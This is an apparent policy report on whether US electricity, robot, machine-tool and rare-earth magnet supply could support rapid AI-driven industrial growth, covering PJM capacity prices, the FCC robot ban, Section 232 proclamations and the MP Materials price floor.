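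Consumer advocates from five states say that FERC's June order for PJM does not settle who pays for shared upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). The Energy Department has asked PJM to track which projects open, shrink or disappear, so that it can charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Technology companies have also pledged to cover their costs, but some experts doubt that the pledge will protect homeowners because it is voluntary (Washington Examiner, *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*).

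The dispute has already delayed new supply. PJM had planned to start taking offers for its special power purchase on September 30, but postponed it after FERC approved only part of the plan and raised concerns about how PJM would divide the cost (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

The best evidence of harm to households comes from PJM's auctions, which set the price paid to power plants for being available. That price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28. If its supplier passed on the full amount, a household that uses 3 kW at peak times would pay about $30 a month at the later price, compared with less than $3 at the earlier one. PJM's market monitor attributed about half the cost of three recent auctions, or $23 billion, to existing and expected data centers. Plant closures and changes to the auction rules also contributed.

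However, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that, across the country, states with faster growth in electricity demand had generally seen smaller price increases since 2019. When a grid has spare capacity, new customers share its fixed costs, but PJM shows that prices can rise once that capacity runs out. Together, these findings suggest that data centers will raise bills more often as demand keeps growing, unless new supply arrives first or the companies pay for it.

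### Power for data centers and power for factories

An intelligence explosion would need tens of gigawatts of electricity at a limited number of sites. AI companies can afford expensive electricity because chips make up most of the cost of computing. They can also shift some work between locations. FERC's faster grid-connection studies, interruptible service and on-site gas generation all suit these companies well.

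An industrial explosion would need power for smelters, steel mills, mines and many ordinary factories, which are less able than data centers to pay a premium for it. Making a metric ton of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours. That electricity costs $560 at $40 per megawatt-hour but $1,400 at $100, or roughly half the metal's usual price. A smelter making 750,000 tons a year would draw about 1.2 GW around the clock, and it can't shut down for long because the molten metal solidifies after several hours without power.

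FERC says that its June orders cover manufacturing as well as data centers, so a smelter should benefit from faster studies. But a robot factory using 20 MW would fall below the proposed 50 MW threshold. Transmission lines and new grid-connected plants help every kind of customer, while a gas plant on a data center's site may only make factories wait longer for turbines. The quickest federal measures therefore favor the intelligence explosion over industrial growth, which depends more on the slower ones.

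The United States uses about 4,200 TWh of electricity a year, an average of 480 GW. On the output assumptions above, the plants planned for 2026 would supply an average of about 18 GW. At that pace, doubling the electricity supply would take about 27 years, even if no old plant closed. China added much more in 2025, and at that pace would double its supply in roughly ten years, allowing for the lower average output of its solar and wind farms. To double its supply in four years, as in Binder's model, the United States would have to add power plants nearly seven times as fast as it planned to in 2026, and it would first need the factories to make their turbines, panels and transformers.

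## Robots, machine tools and the proposals for a national strategy

Turbine and transformer factories need robots and machine tools. The United States imports about half of its machine tools and most of its industrial robots. Robot makers have been asking for a national strategy since 2025. By early December 2026 the government had restricted one class of foreign robots and ordered trade talks on the rest, but it had apparently not adopted a strategy.

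### The parts of a robot

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine that moves tools or parts along at least three axes. Most are fixed arms with about six joints. A humanoid commonly has 20 to 40 powered joints in its body and more in its fingers.

In a typical robot joint, an electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer, a compact set of gears, slows the movement and multiplies the force. One common design has a flexible toothed ring inside a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. If the flexible ring has 200 teeth and the rigid one has 202, each turn of the motor moves the joint by two teeth, so the motor must turn 100 times (200/2) to turn the joint once. A sensor measures the joint's position, and a controller corrects the motor many times a second.

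The longer a robot's arm, the more a small error in its joint gears shifts the tip. If a shoulder joint is off by a sixtieth of a degree, the tip of a 1.5-meter arm is off by about 0.4 millimeters, which is too much for many assembly jobs. Few companies can make large numbers of reducers, the gear units in the joints, that are precise enough for those jobs.

| Part | In an industrial arm | In a humanoid | Leading makers |
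|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | about six | 20 to 40, plus hands | Yaskawa and Fanuc (Japan), Inovance (China) |
| Reducers | about six | in most rotating joints | Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), Leaderdrive (China) |
| Screws that turn rotation into a straight push | few | often in the legs and arms | Schaeffler (Germany), Rollvis (Switzerland), THK (Japan) |
| Sensors | joint position, sometimes cameras | joint position, cameras, force and touch | Heidenhain (Germany), Sony (Japan), Cognex (United States) |
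| Batteries | none | one pack | CATL (China), LG Energy Solution (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) |
| Controllers | a cabinet beside the arm | an onboard computer that runs AI | Fanuc (Japan), Siemens (Germany), Nvidia (United States) |

The motors also need strong magnets, most of which come from China. Nvidia gives the United States a strong position in the computers that run humanoids, but no American company leads in motors, reducers or screws.

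Fanuc, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have announced plans to expand robot production in the United States, according to the Taiwanese outlet Yam News (*美國評估進口機器人威脅國安*, 2026). Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the components company Novanta, worries more about the lack of American sensors, actuators (the motor-and-gear units that move joints) and precision gears. New assembly plants would not fill that gap and could increase imports of parts.

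Large-scale humanoid production would strain the parts suppliers most. Factories worldwide installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to a summary from the industry's international association, *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). At six joints each, those robots needed about 3.6 million sets of motors and gears. One million humanoids with 28 joints each would need 28 million sets, nearly eight times as many. Building 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, Epoch AI's figure, would require 140 to 420 million.

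### Machine tools and self-expanding production

Machine tools make the gears, screws and bearings in robots, as well as the parts of other machine tools. A country that can build every kind of machine tool can therefore expand its machinery industry with its own output. Robots can load the machines and assemble the parts, but they can't grind gears to the required precision without machine tools.

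Suppose a country has 1,000 machine tools, and each can cut the parts for two more in a year. If 200 of them work on parts for machine tools and the rest make cars and aircraft, the stock grows by 400 a year, or 40%. But suppose the country can't make gear grinders and needs one for every 50 new machine tools. It then has to import eight grinders a year. If foreign suppliers send only four, the country can add just 200 machine tools, and growth falls to 20%.

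The United States made $7.0 billion of machine tools in 2025, exported $1.4 billion and imported $5.8 billion, according to *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026). American plants make simpler mills and lathes in volume, while Japan, Germany and Switzerland supply most of the precise machines. The average imported machining center cost about $196,000 in 2024, roughly twice Sun's estimate for one from Haas, North America's largest machine tool builder.

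| Type | What it does | US imports, 2025 | US production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming and stamping | presses metal into shape | $1.48 billion | no confirmed volume builder at the high end |
| Machining centers | cut complex parts with changing tools | $1.43 billion | volume production, except at the high end |
| Lathes | shape a spinning part | $1.03 billion | volume production, except at the high end |
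| Electrical discharge, laser and waterjet | cut without a blade | $0.89 billion | volume production, except at the high end |
| Grinders | give gears, screws and bearings a precise finish | $0.44 billion | no confirmed volume builder at the high end |
| Gear, broaching and sawing | cut teeth, slots and blanks | $0.25 billion | no confirmed volume builder of high-end gear machines |

Grinders and gear machines are among the smallest categories of US machine tool imports, but robot production depends heavily on both. In the first nine months of 2026, imports of grinders rose 29.5% and imports of gear machines rose 76.7%, compared with 9.6% for machine tools as a whole.

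US machine tool output would have to rise by 83%, or about 0.87 doublings, to replace all imports at 2025 levels of demand. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times its present level, or four doublings. US orders for machine tools grew 45% in the first nine months of 2026, to $5.76 billion, after falling for three years. Sun expects purchases to average $12.7 billion to $15.4 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, up from $11.4 billion in 2025.

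Binder's model suggests that the machinery industry could double within months. Sun gives reasons to doubt this for the early years: American builders lack skilled workers, castings and imported components. AI that directed less experienced workers might ease the labor shortage, but it would help less with castings, which need foundries, or with a grinder's precision screws and bearings, which have to be made on other grinders.

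### Robot numbers in the United States and China

The United States installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, 12% more than in 2024, as Stan reports from International Federation of Robotics data. The federation estimates that China installed about ten times as many.

| Measure | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installations, 2024 | 34,200 | 295,000 | 542,000 |
| Installations, 2025 | almost 38,500 | about ten times the US number (estimate) | over 600,000 |
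| Robots in use, 2024 | 393,700 | over 2 million | about 4.6 million |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, latest | roughly 300 | 166 | 152 |

The US robot stock for 2024 comes from Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025). China's robot density comes from The Robot Report's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026), which ranks the United States eighth in the world, ahead of China. The US density is a rough estimate, obtained by dividing 393,700 robots by about 13 million manufacturing workers.

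China's newer robot density figure is lower than the IFR figure of 470 for 2023, but not because China has removed robots from its factories. The newer figure implies about 120 million manufacturing workers, far more than the older one did. Density shows how automated a typical factory is, and the United States does well on that measure. The total number of robots is a better guide to how much a country can build, and China has about five times as many as the United States.

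Most new robots in the United States replace old ones. Companies installed 34,200 in 2024, but the country's stock grew by only about 11,500, or 3%. At that rate, the stock would take more than 23 years to double. The world's stock grew 9% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about eight years.

China has also become a major producer of robots. Chinese companies supplied 57% of their home market in 2024, up from about 28% over the previous decade, according to an IFR release on Presseportal. They sold about 168,000 robots there, nearly five times as many as all American buyers installed. China's lead is even larger in humanoid robots, with roughly 85% of the world market, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products over national security* (2026).

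### The strategy proposals and their progress

China adopted a national robotics strategy about ten years ago. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robots at the center of the industrial system and directs AI research toward physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). American proposals borrow parts of this approach, though none would give the government as much control over industry.

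The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), which represents robot suppliers and users, published its proposal in March 2025, calling for a federal robotics office, tax incentives for companies that buy robots, training programs and more research funding. In Congress, members of both parties sponsored the National Commission on Robotics Act, which would set up an expert commission to study American competitiveness and recommend policies. A commission would be slow, since a similar one for AI, which Congress created in August 2018, delivered its final report in March 2021.

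Other proposals would restrict Chinese robots. The chief executive of Standard Bots, an American industrial robot maker, told a congressional committee that the United States should consider banning Chinese robots or imposing tariffs on them, Semafor reports. A Senate bill would stop federal agencies from using humanoids developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would protect government buildings from spying, but private factories could still buy the same machines.

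The Commerce Department invited makers of humanoids and factory robots to a roundtable on March 10, 2026, to discuss supply chains and obstacles to production. The AI Action Plan had recommended this kind of meeting. The department said the talks were separate from its work on tariffs.

The administration was also considering an executive order on robotics, according to a December 2025 Politico story that Semafor cites. Executives expected a national strategy, possibly including the order, in the first half of 2026. In April, *National robotics push caught in delayed Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the White House was holding back policies that mentioned China until Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping. The war in Iran had postponed the meeting from March to May.

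There was still no national strategy that autumn. In September, Ellen Rumley and Allison Okamura wrote in Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) that researchers and companies were looking for a coherent strategy. As of early December, there seems to be no signed robotics order or law creating a commission. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by the first days of January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

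### What each measure would do

| Measure | How it could raise production | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Tax incentives for buyers | makes automation cheaper, which increases orders | the orders may go to foreign makers |
| Government purchases | gives makers steady demand | agencies may want different robots from those that factories need |
| Safety standards | lets companies use new robots near people | shortages of parts |
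| Research funding | improves robot hands, control and reliability | the cost of large-scale production |
| Training | supplies people who can program, install and repair robots | slow delivery of machines |
| Limits on Chinese robots | reserves sales for other makers | dependence on Chinese parts |

The 2025 budget law already lets companies deduct the full cost of new machinery in its first year, so any new tax incentive would have to add to that benefit. For a $250,000 robot installation, at the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the deduction saves $52,500 immediately instead of over several years. A 10% tax credit for robots would save another $25,000. The credit would help small manufacturers most, because they have less money to invest.

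The Defense Department is already a large customer. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026 and $53.6 billion for autonomous systems and drones for 2027, according to Rumley and Okamura. The 2027 request is almost five times what all American companies spent on machine tools in 2025. But the department mostly pays for research and military equipment, and its mandate doesn't cover helping manufacturers produce civilian robots at scale. Spending some of that money on long-term orders of standard motors and reducers could help both military and civilian producers.

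Humanoid robots need new safety standards, which cost little. A factory usually makes a robot arm safe by cutting its power or putting it behind a fence, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. Until standards bodies agree on how to test for this risk, most companies will keep humanoids away from their workers.

### The ban on foreign mobile robots

The strongest federal measure so far came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves devices that use radio signals. On July 28, 2026, it added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security (FCC, 2026). The FCC will no longer authorize new models of these robots, so companies can't import or sell them. A White House group had warned that foreign governments could take control of such robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans.

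The FCC's ban covers humanoids, four-legged robots and the mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses. Fenwick's *FCC bans new foreign produced advanced robotic devices and power inverters* explains that a device must be mobile to meet the definition, so the ban excludes fixed arms, which do most industrial robot work. Because the ban applies to new authorizations, it does not by itself withdraw approval from models already on sale.

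The ban mainly affects China, but it applies to every foreign country. A South Korean or German company also needs approval from the Defense Department, which the notice calls the Department of War, before it can sell a new humanoid. The FCC imposed similar limits on foreign drones in December 2025 and had updated them four times by July 21, 2026. They now include temporary exceptions for some drones that the military has cleared or that contain enough American content. The robot ban could gain similar exceptions if American makers can't meet demand.

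The ban gives American humanoid companies a protected home market, but many of them rely on Chinese-built hardware. In a takeoff, protection would help them little if they couldn't get enough motors or screws. The same FCC notice restricts foreign power inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid, so it could slow the growth of the power supply that robot factories would need.

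### The October 2026 proclamation on robots and machinery

The Section 232 investigation that led to the proclamation of October 28, 2026 covers fixed robots and machine tools. According to the Chinese outlet Phoenix's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全* (2026), it includes computer-controlled cutting machines, presses, furnaces, laser cutters and tools for welding and handling parts. Imports were found to threaten national security partly because these machines are needed to build aircraft, ships and weapons and are used in all 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

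Trump ordered the Commerce Secretary and the US Trade Representative to negotiate with trading partners of their choice and report within 180 days, by April 26, 2027. He did not impose a new duty, but if the talks fail or an agreement doesn't work, he can impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a program to encourage investment in American production.

This was the third time in about three months that the administration had chosen talks after a Section 232 investigation, having done the same for wind turbines and commercial aircraft. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, took the proclamation as a strong sign that the government would support a domestic supply chain, though that support has yet to take a definite form.

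A quota would be riskier than a tariff in a takeoff. A company that badly needs a grinder can still import one if it pays the tariff, but not once the country has reached its quota. If the government froze machine tool imports at $5.8 billion a year and demand doubled from $11.4 billion to $22.8 billion, domestic makers would have to supply $17 billion, about three times the $5.6 billion they sold at home in 2025. They could not expand that quickly, so fewer factories would get equipment.

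The government has negotiated limits on machine tool imports before. After a Section 232 case in the 1980s, President Reagan sought export restraints from Japan and Taiwan instead of imposing a tariff, and both accepted limits from 1987. Several Japanese makers opened or expanded plants in the United States. The limits may have encouraged this, but the country still imports half of its machine tools.

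### Protecting machine makers or equipping factories

Tariffs or quotas on machines would protect American machine makers at the expense of chip suppliers, transformer plants and robot makers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its *Chamber Section 232 Robotics and Industrial Machinery Comments* that tariffs would push new investment abroad, because a factory in another country could buy the same machine without the tariff.

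The metal tariffs already apply to many imported machines. In April 2026 Trump set a temporary 15% rate for fixed industrial machinery and power equipment, according to The White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. The duty applies to a product's full value, including its motors and electronics, and will rise to 25% in 2028. It can make robots, among other products, more expensive.

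How much the duty hurts a factory depends on the machine it buys. Suppose a factory spends $250,000 on a welding station with an $80,000 imported robot arm. At 15%, the duty adds $12,000, or almost 5% of the station's cost. If the factory also needs a $500,000 imported gear grinder, the duty adds another $75,000, or $125,000 after the increase in 2028. A factory can avoid the duty on an ordinary milling machine by buying from Haas, an American company, but it may find no American supplier of precision grinders. In that case, the duty raises the cost of making reducers without bringing orders to a domestic grinder company.

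A production subsidy would avoid this conflict because it wouldn't make new factories more expensive. Paying American machine tool builders 25% of the value of their output would cost the government about $1.75 billion a year at 2025 production levels, less than a twentieth of the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act set aside for chip manufacturing. A 25% tariff on 2025 imports would take $1.45 billion from factories buying equipment. The subsidy would work best if it favored precision grinders and gear machines, since American companies already make simpler machines in volume. It might still fail if builders couldn't find castings and skilled workers.

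Restricting only Chinese robots would do less harm, because American factories still buy few of them. ITIF wants the government to sharply limit or ban these imports before factories buy more. China analysts at CSIS warn that American factories may have to buy Chinese equipment as China's output grows, and they recommend closer cooperation with Japan and Europe. The two proposals are fairly compatible, because the United States can reject Chinese machines only while other countries supply enough alternatives. Tariffs on Japanese and German machine tools would therefore undermine a ban on Chinese ones.

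### How ready are the robots?

Industrial robot arms are a mature technology. They weld cars, load machine tools and handle chips, and Fanuc has used robots to help build other robots in Japan for more than two decades. The arms work best when each part arrives in the same position. People still do most of the work that varies, such as handling cables, fixing jams and setting up a new production line. Humanoid robots could help with this work because they could use tools and workplaces designed for people.

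Most humanoid robots today work in confined industrial spaces such as car factories and warehouses, according to Digital Journal. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its AI models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This proof of concept shows that a general AI model can control a robot in a working factory, but not that the robot is cheaper or faster than a person.

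Whether a 96% success rate is good enough depends on what happens after a mistake. A robot that picks one part a minute with that success rate makes about 2.4 mistakes an hour. If a person takes two minutes to correct each one, the robot needs almost five minutes of help an hour, and one attendant could look after about 12 robots. That might already save a lot of labor. But if each mistake stopped the whole production line, the robot would be useless.

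Assembling a machine is also harder than packing parts. If a job has 50 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 96% of the time, it completes the job without an error only about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰). To complete 90% of jobs without an error, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step. Robots that can detect and correct their mistakes could work with a lower rate, so recovery from errors may matter as much as the success rate.

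Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026* describes humanoid makers as under pressure to prove that their robots are efficient in real workplaces. An industrial explosion would require far more, including robots that repair machines and build new factories. The Mercedes-Benz trial makes the stage of AI-directed labor look closer, since people could handle exceptions while robots did repetitive tasks. Fully autonomous factories seem well beyond what humanoids can do today.

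### Does robotics need a strategy of its own?

Opponents of a special strategy can point out that American companies increased their robot purchases by 12% in 2025 without one, and that the United States already has more robots per manufacturing worker than China. They can also argue that a manufacturer will buy a robot when it saves money, so a government program may pay for purchases that would have happened anyway. In its comments to the Commerce Department, the NAM (2025), the largest American manufacturers' association, praised general measures such as tax cuts, faster permits and worker training. These measures help factories whether they need robots or something else.

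A national strategy could also back the wrong technology. A factory designed for automation may do better with fixed arms and wheeled machines than with humanoids, despite the attention humanoids attract. A government that subsidized humanoid assembly in 2026 could end up with plants for a design that companies abandoned a few years later.

Supporters of a strategy reply that waiting could do more harm. Robotics executives cite drones, where American companies led early and then lost the market to larger Chinese producers. China also gives its producers much more support, including a fund of about 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI and robotics startups. Private companies may be slow to respond because makers of reducers won't build large plants until robot makers order more, while robot makers can't promise low prices until parts become cheaper. Guaranteed government orders could get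 both to expand.

This argument is stronger for parts and precision machine tools than for finished robots. Gears, screws and grinders will be useful whichever robot design succeeds, and learning to make them well takes years. A national strategy could also resolve the conflict with the metal tariffs. The tariff rate on machinery will rise in 2028, when companies will be buying equipment for some of the factories they are now planning.

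## Rare earths, magnets and supply from allies

Almost every motor in a robot joint contains magnets made with rare earths. These elements are fairly common in the earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. A factory that ran out of the magnets would have to stop, even if it had all the gears and machine tools it needed. Magnets account for about 95% of rare-earth consumption by value, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). China leads at every step of making them.

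### From the mine to a robot motor

A mining company crushes the ore and concentrates the useful minerals. A refinery then separates the concentrate into oxides of individual elements, which is difficult because the elements are chemically similar. Another plant turns the oxides into metal, which it melts with iron and boron to make an alloy. The magnet factory grinds the alloy into powder, presses it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and bakes it solid.

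The motor maker fixes the finished magnets to a rotor and surrounds it with copper coils. Current in the coils creates a moving magnetic field that pulls the rotor around. Stronger magnets allow a lighter motor, which is especially useful in a humanoid robot because each joint must lift the motors farther along the limb.

Neodymium and praseodymium (together NdPr) give the magnet its strength. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths, stop it from weakening when the motor gets hot.

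| Step | China's share of world output | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% in 2024 | second-largest producer, from one mine in California |
| Separation into oxides | 91% in 2024, 85% in 2025 | 2,599 metric tons of NdPr oxide from MP Materials in 2025 |
| Metal and alloy | no separate figure, but a severe shortage of plants elsewhere | small; MP has sent oxide to Vietnam for conversion |
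| Magnets | 94% in 2024 | about 300 metric tons in 2025 |

China made only about half of the world's high-performance magnets in 2005. Its share of refining has recently slipped. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) attributes this to new US projects and higher output in Malaysia.

The US gap is widest at the last step of the supply chain, making magnets. A plant making 10,000 tons of magnets a year needs a little under 4,000 tons of NdPr oxide, according to Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025), in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*. At that rate, MP's 2025 oxide output was enough for about 6,500 tons of magnets, more than 20 times what American factories made. Until 2022, MP earned over 95% of its revenue by selling concentrate to a Chinese company.

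Gallium, which is used in chips and power equipment, has a shorter supply chain than magnets. Refineries that process bauxite for aluminum can recover small amounts of gallium from their chemical liquor. Other plants purify the metal and turn it into materials such as gallium nitride, which makes power converters for data centers smaller and more efficient. China produces nearly all newly refined gallium. The trade publication Enlit reports that the IEA ranks it among the materials most exposed to a supply disruption. But the world uses so little gallium that adding recovery equipment to a few refineries elsewhere would greatly reduce dependence on China, whereas replacing Chinese magnets requires a series of new plants.

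### China's export controls and the truce

China has three sets of controls that matter here, and the trade truce suspended only two of them.

| Introduced | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; tightens checks on graphite | suspended until January 27, 2027, except for military users |
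| April 2025 | requires licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them | in force |
| October 2025 | adds five rare earths, processing equipment, some battery materials, and foreign goods with Chinese rare-earth content | suspended until January 10, 2027 |

China renewed its suspension of the October 2025 rules one day before the suspension was due to end, as part of a wider pause in trade measures during talks between the two governments, AsiaOne reports. The rules therefore have not taken effect, but China could apply them in January. The 2024 ban on sales to the US military remains in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

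The April 2025 licensing requirements have done the most damage so far. The truce left them in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Exports of the controlled metals and magnets fell sharply in April and May 2025, and some carmakers cut production or briefly closed plants. Shipments recovered after China began granting licenses, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told the Senate in July 2026 that the United States was still not getting enough critical minerals from China (Seth, *US not getting enough critical minerals from China, Greer warns Senate*, 2026). A licensing office can restrict supply without announcing a ban by taking longer over each application.

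The IEA estimates that full use of the October rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure is the value of all the cars, electronics and other goods that depend on the affected materials, so it is an upper limit, not a forecast of losses.

The restrictions on processing equipment may matter more for an industrial explosion than those on the metals. Very few companies outside China make the furnaces, casting machines and presses for a magnet plant, and delivery can take several years. If China blocked sales of this equipment, other countries would struggle to expand magnet production even with plenty of ore.

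### How the MP Materials deal works

MP Materials runs the only US rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to support it in five ways:

- It invested $400 million for a stake worth about 15% of the company.
- It guaranteed MP at least $110 per kilogram of NdPr for ten years.
- It guaranteed buyers for every magnet from a new factory, called 10X, for ten years after construction.
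- It lent $150 million for equipment to separate heavy rare earths.
- It will receive a share of profits above a set level.

Two banks separately agreed to lend $1 billion for the factory. According to Magnetics Magazine's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Public-Private Partnership with the Department of Defense*, the department guaranteed that defense and commercial customers together would buy all the magnets, so the military does not have to use them all.

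The price floor is a contract for difference. MP sells at the market price, P, and the government pays the rest:

payment per kilogram = max(0, $110 − P)

The table shows the formula's results for MP's 2025 output of 2,599 tons and for the 6,500 tons the mine could produce after a planned expansion. The lowest price, $51, is the average MP received in 2024.

| Market price per kg | Government pays per kg | MP receives per kg | Yearly cost at 2,599 tons | Yearly cost at 6,500 tons |
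|---|---|---|---|---|
| $51 | $59 | $110 | $153 million | $384 million |
| $80 | $30 | $110 | $78 million | $195 million |
| $110 | 0 | $110 | 0 | 0 |
| $140 | 0 | $140 | 0 | 0 |

Price-floor payments began on October 1, 2025, according to MP Materials (2025). For the first quarter of 2026, MP Materials (2026) reported $42.3 million of price-floor income, compared with $90.6 million of revenue. The company lost $8 million and would have lost about $50 million without the payments, before any tax effects.

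A price floor protects a producer from low prices, which a construction grant cannot do. Mountain Pass's previous owner went bankrupt in 2015 after rare-earth prices fell, and a cobalt mine in Idaho suspended operations because of low prices even though it had received a Defense Department grant. With the floor, MP can keep running if Chinese producers cut prices again. MP's customers still pay the market price, so the floor doesn't make American motors more expensive, as a tariff would.

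The terms are generous to MP. Kannan and colleagues estimate that MP spends $50 to $60 to produce a kilogram of NdPr oxide and aims to reach $40 at full capacity. At $40, it would make $70 on every kilogram at the guaranteed price of $110. The government recovers part of this by taking the first $30 million of yearly earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) above $140 million, and half of everything above $170 million. If MP earned $200 million, the government would receive $45 million.

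The guarantee could also discourage competitors. At a market price of $51, a rival with costs of $55 would lose $4 on every kilogram, while MP, with the same costs, would make a profit of $55. The government has since supported other companies. McGuire (2026), in *Washington's five-week rare earths funding surge*, counts seven rare-earth and magnet deals in five weeks, worth more than $4 billion in total.

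### Planned magnets and possible robots

US demand for the most common type of rare-earth magnet was about 48,000 tons in 2025, according to consultancy figures in BNN Bloomberg's *Trump may need to allow Chinese minerals as U.S. industry struggles* (2026). American companies expected to have 5,000 tons of yearly capacity by the end of 2026. MP Materials has broken ground on 10X, a magnet factory in Northlake, Texas. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* gives 10X an opening date of 2028 and a capacity of 10,000 tons, but Kannan and colleagues attribute 3,000 of those tons to MP's existing factory in Texas. Adding only the 7,000 tons that are clearly new would bring national capacity to about 12,000 tons.

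There is no good public figure for the weight of the magnets in a typical humanoid robot, so the table uses an assumed 2.8 kilograms per robot, based on 28 joints with 100 grams of magnets each. The 5 million and 15 million cases come from Epoch AI's range.

| | Metric tons of magnets a year | Compared with 2025 US demand |
|---|---|---|
| US output, 2025 | 300 | 0.6% |
| US capacity, planned for end of 2026 | 5,000 | 10% |
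| US capacity with 10X, 2028 | about 12,000 | 25% |
| Needed for 1 million humanoids | 2,800 | 6% |
| Needed for 5 million | 14,000 | 29% |
| Needed for 15 million | 42,000 | 88% |

By 2028, US plants could make enough magnets for a million humanoid robots a year if robots got priority over other uses, but not enough for five million, even if cars, weapons and wind turbines got none. Building 15 million humanoids in addition to existing uses would take about 90,000 tons of magnets.

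The demand figure is uncertain. A federal investigation estimated that the US needed just over 16,000 tons of magnets in 2020, including those inside imported goods. Demand probably did not triple in five years, so the two estimates must cover different things. By the lower estimate, planned US capacity looks much closer to adequate for today's economy, but it would still fall short for a large robot build-out.

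Dysprosium supply is a tighter limit than magnet-making capacity. Mountain Pass ore contains so little that even the expanded mine would yield less than 20 tons a year. Depending on the design, 10,000 tons of magnets can need between 50 and 1,000 tons of heavy rare earths, so 20 tons would be enough for 4,000 tons of magnets, or 1.4 million robots, at the low end of that range, but only about 70,000 robots at the high end. MP plans to buy material from other mines and recycle old magnets, but more than 99% of the clay mining that supplies most heavy rare earths takes place in China and Myanmar. Magnets with little or no dysprosium would ease the shortage, though Kannan and colleagues expect them to take several years to become widely used.

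Robot makers should easily be able to afford a higher price for secure supply, if it is available. A robot with 2.8 kilograms of magnets uses about 1.1 kilograms of NdPr oxide. Paying $110 per kilogram for the oxide instead of $51 adds about $66, or 0.2% of the $30,000 that Binder assumes for a robot body.

### Stockpiles and purchasing bans

A stockpile is the quickest protection against a cut-off. The 2025 budget law gave the Defense Department $2 billion for its mineral stockpile, and in February 2026 Trump announced Project Vault, a reserve for civilian manufacturers with a $10 billion loan from the Export-Import Bank. The IEA calculates that all countries outside China could hold a year's worth of exposed rare-earth imports at a net operating cost of about $200 million, far less than the value of the production it would protect.

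A reserve of rare earth oxide is of little use to a country that can't make it into magnets, so the United States would also need to stockpile alloy and finished magnets. The reserve would run out sooner if demand grew quickly. If demand doubled every year and supply were cut off after two years, a stockpile equal to one year of today's demand would last less than three months.

The government is also trying to force buyers away from China. From January 1, 2027, federal rules bar the defense industry and some other manufacturers from buying rare earths, magnets, tungsten and certain other metals from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rules give American producers a protected market, but they don't create supply by themselves. US companies have not made tungsten, for example, since 2015. BNN Bloomberg reports that federal support had reached nearly 150 minerals companies by July 2026,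 and that they were still far from meeting domestic needs. That month, Trump signed an order making waivers of the rules harder to get. If officials apply the order strictly, weapons makers may run short of materials, while frequent waivers would weaken the incentive to build new plants.

### Why the administration chose talks over mineral tariffs

On January 14, 2026, the same day he imposed tariffs on a narrow group of chips, Trump declared that imports of processed minerals also threaten national security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Processed Critical Minerals and Their Derivative Products* states that in 2024 the United States imported its entire supply of 12 critical minerals and at least half its supply of another 29. It also states that the country exports rare-earth oxides for processing and then buys them back.

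Trump nevertheless imposed no tariff. He told officials to negotiate with other countries, consider price floors and report within 180 days, by mid-July. He kept the option of setting minimum import prices later, but apparently had not used it by early December. Negotiation was the sensible choice for magnets, because domestic plants supply only 300 tons of a 48,000-ton market and a tariff would mostly tax the factories that need the rest.

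Vice President Vance proposed a broader solution in February, a trading bloc whose members would keep mineral prices up with adjustable tariffs. If the bloc set a floor of $110 for NdPr oxide and a Chinese company offered it at $60, importers would pay a $50 tariff. If the company cut its price to $40, the tariff would rise to $70, so the company would gain no sales by undercutting producers in the bloc.

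Unlike the MP contract, a border price floor makes customers pay the difference between the market price and the floor. It also has to cover finished products, because if it applied only to oxide, a foreign magnet maker could buy oxide at $60 and undersell an American competitor paying $110. Greer has said he wants to include derivative products.

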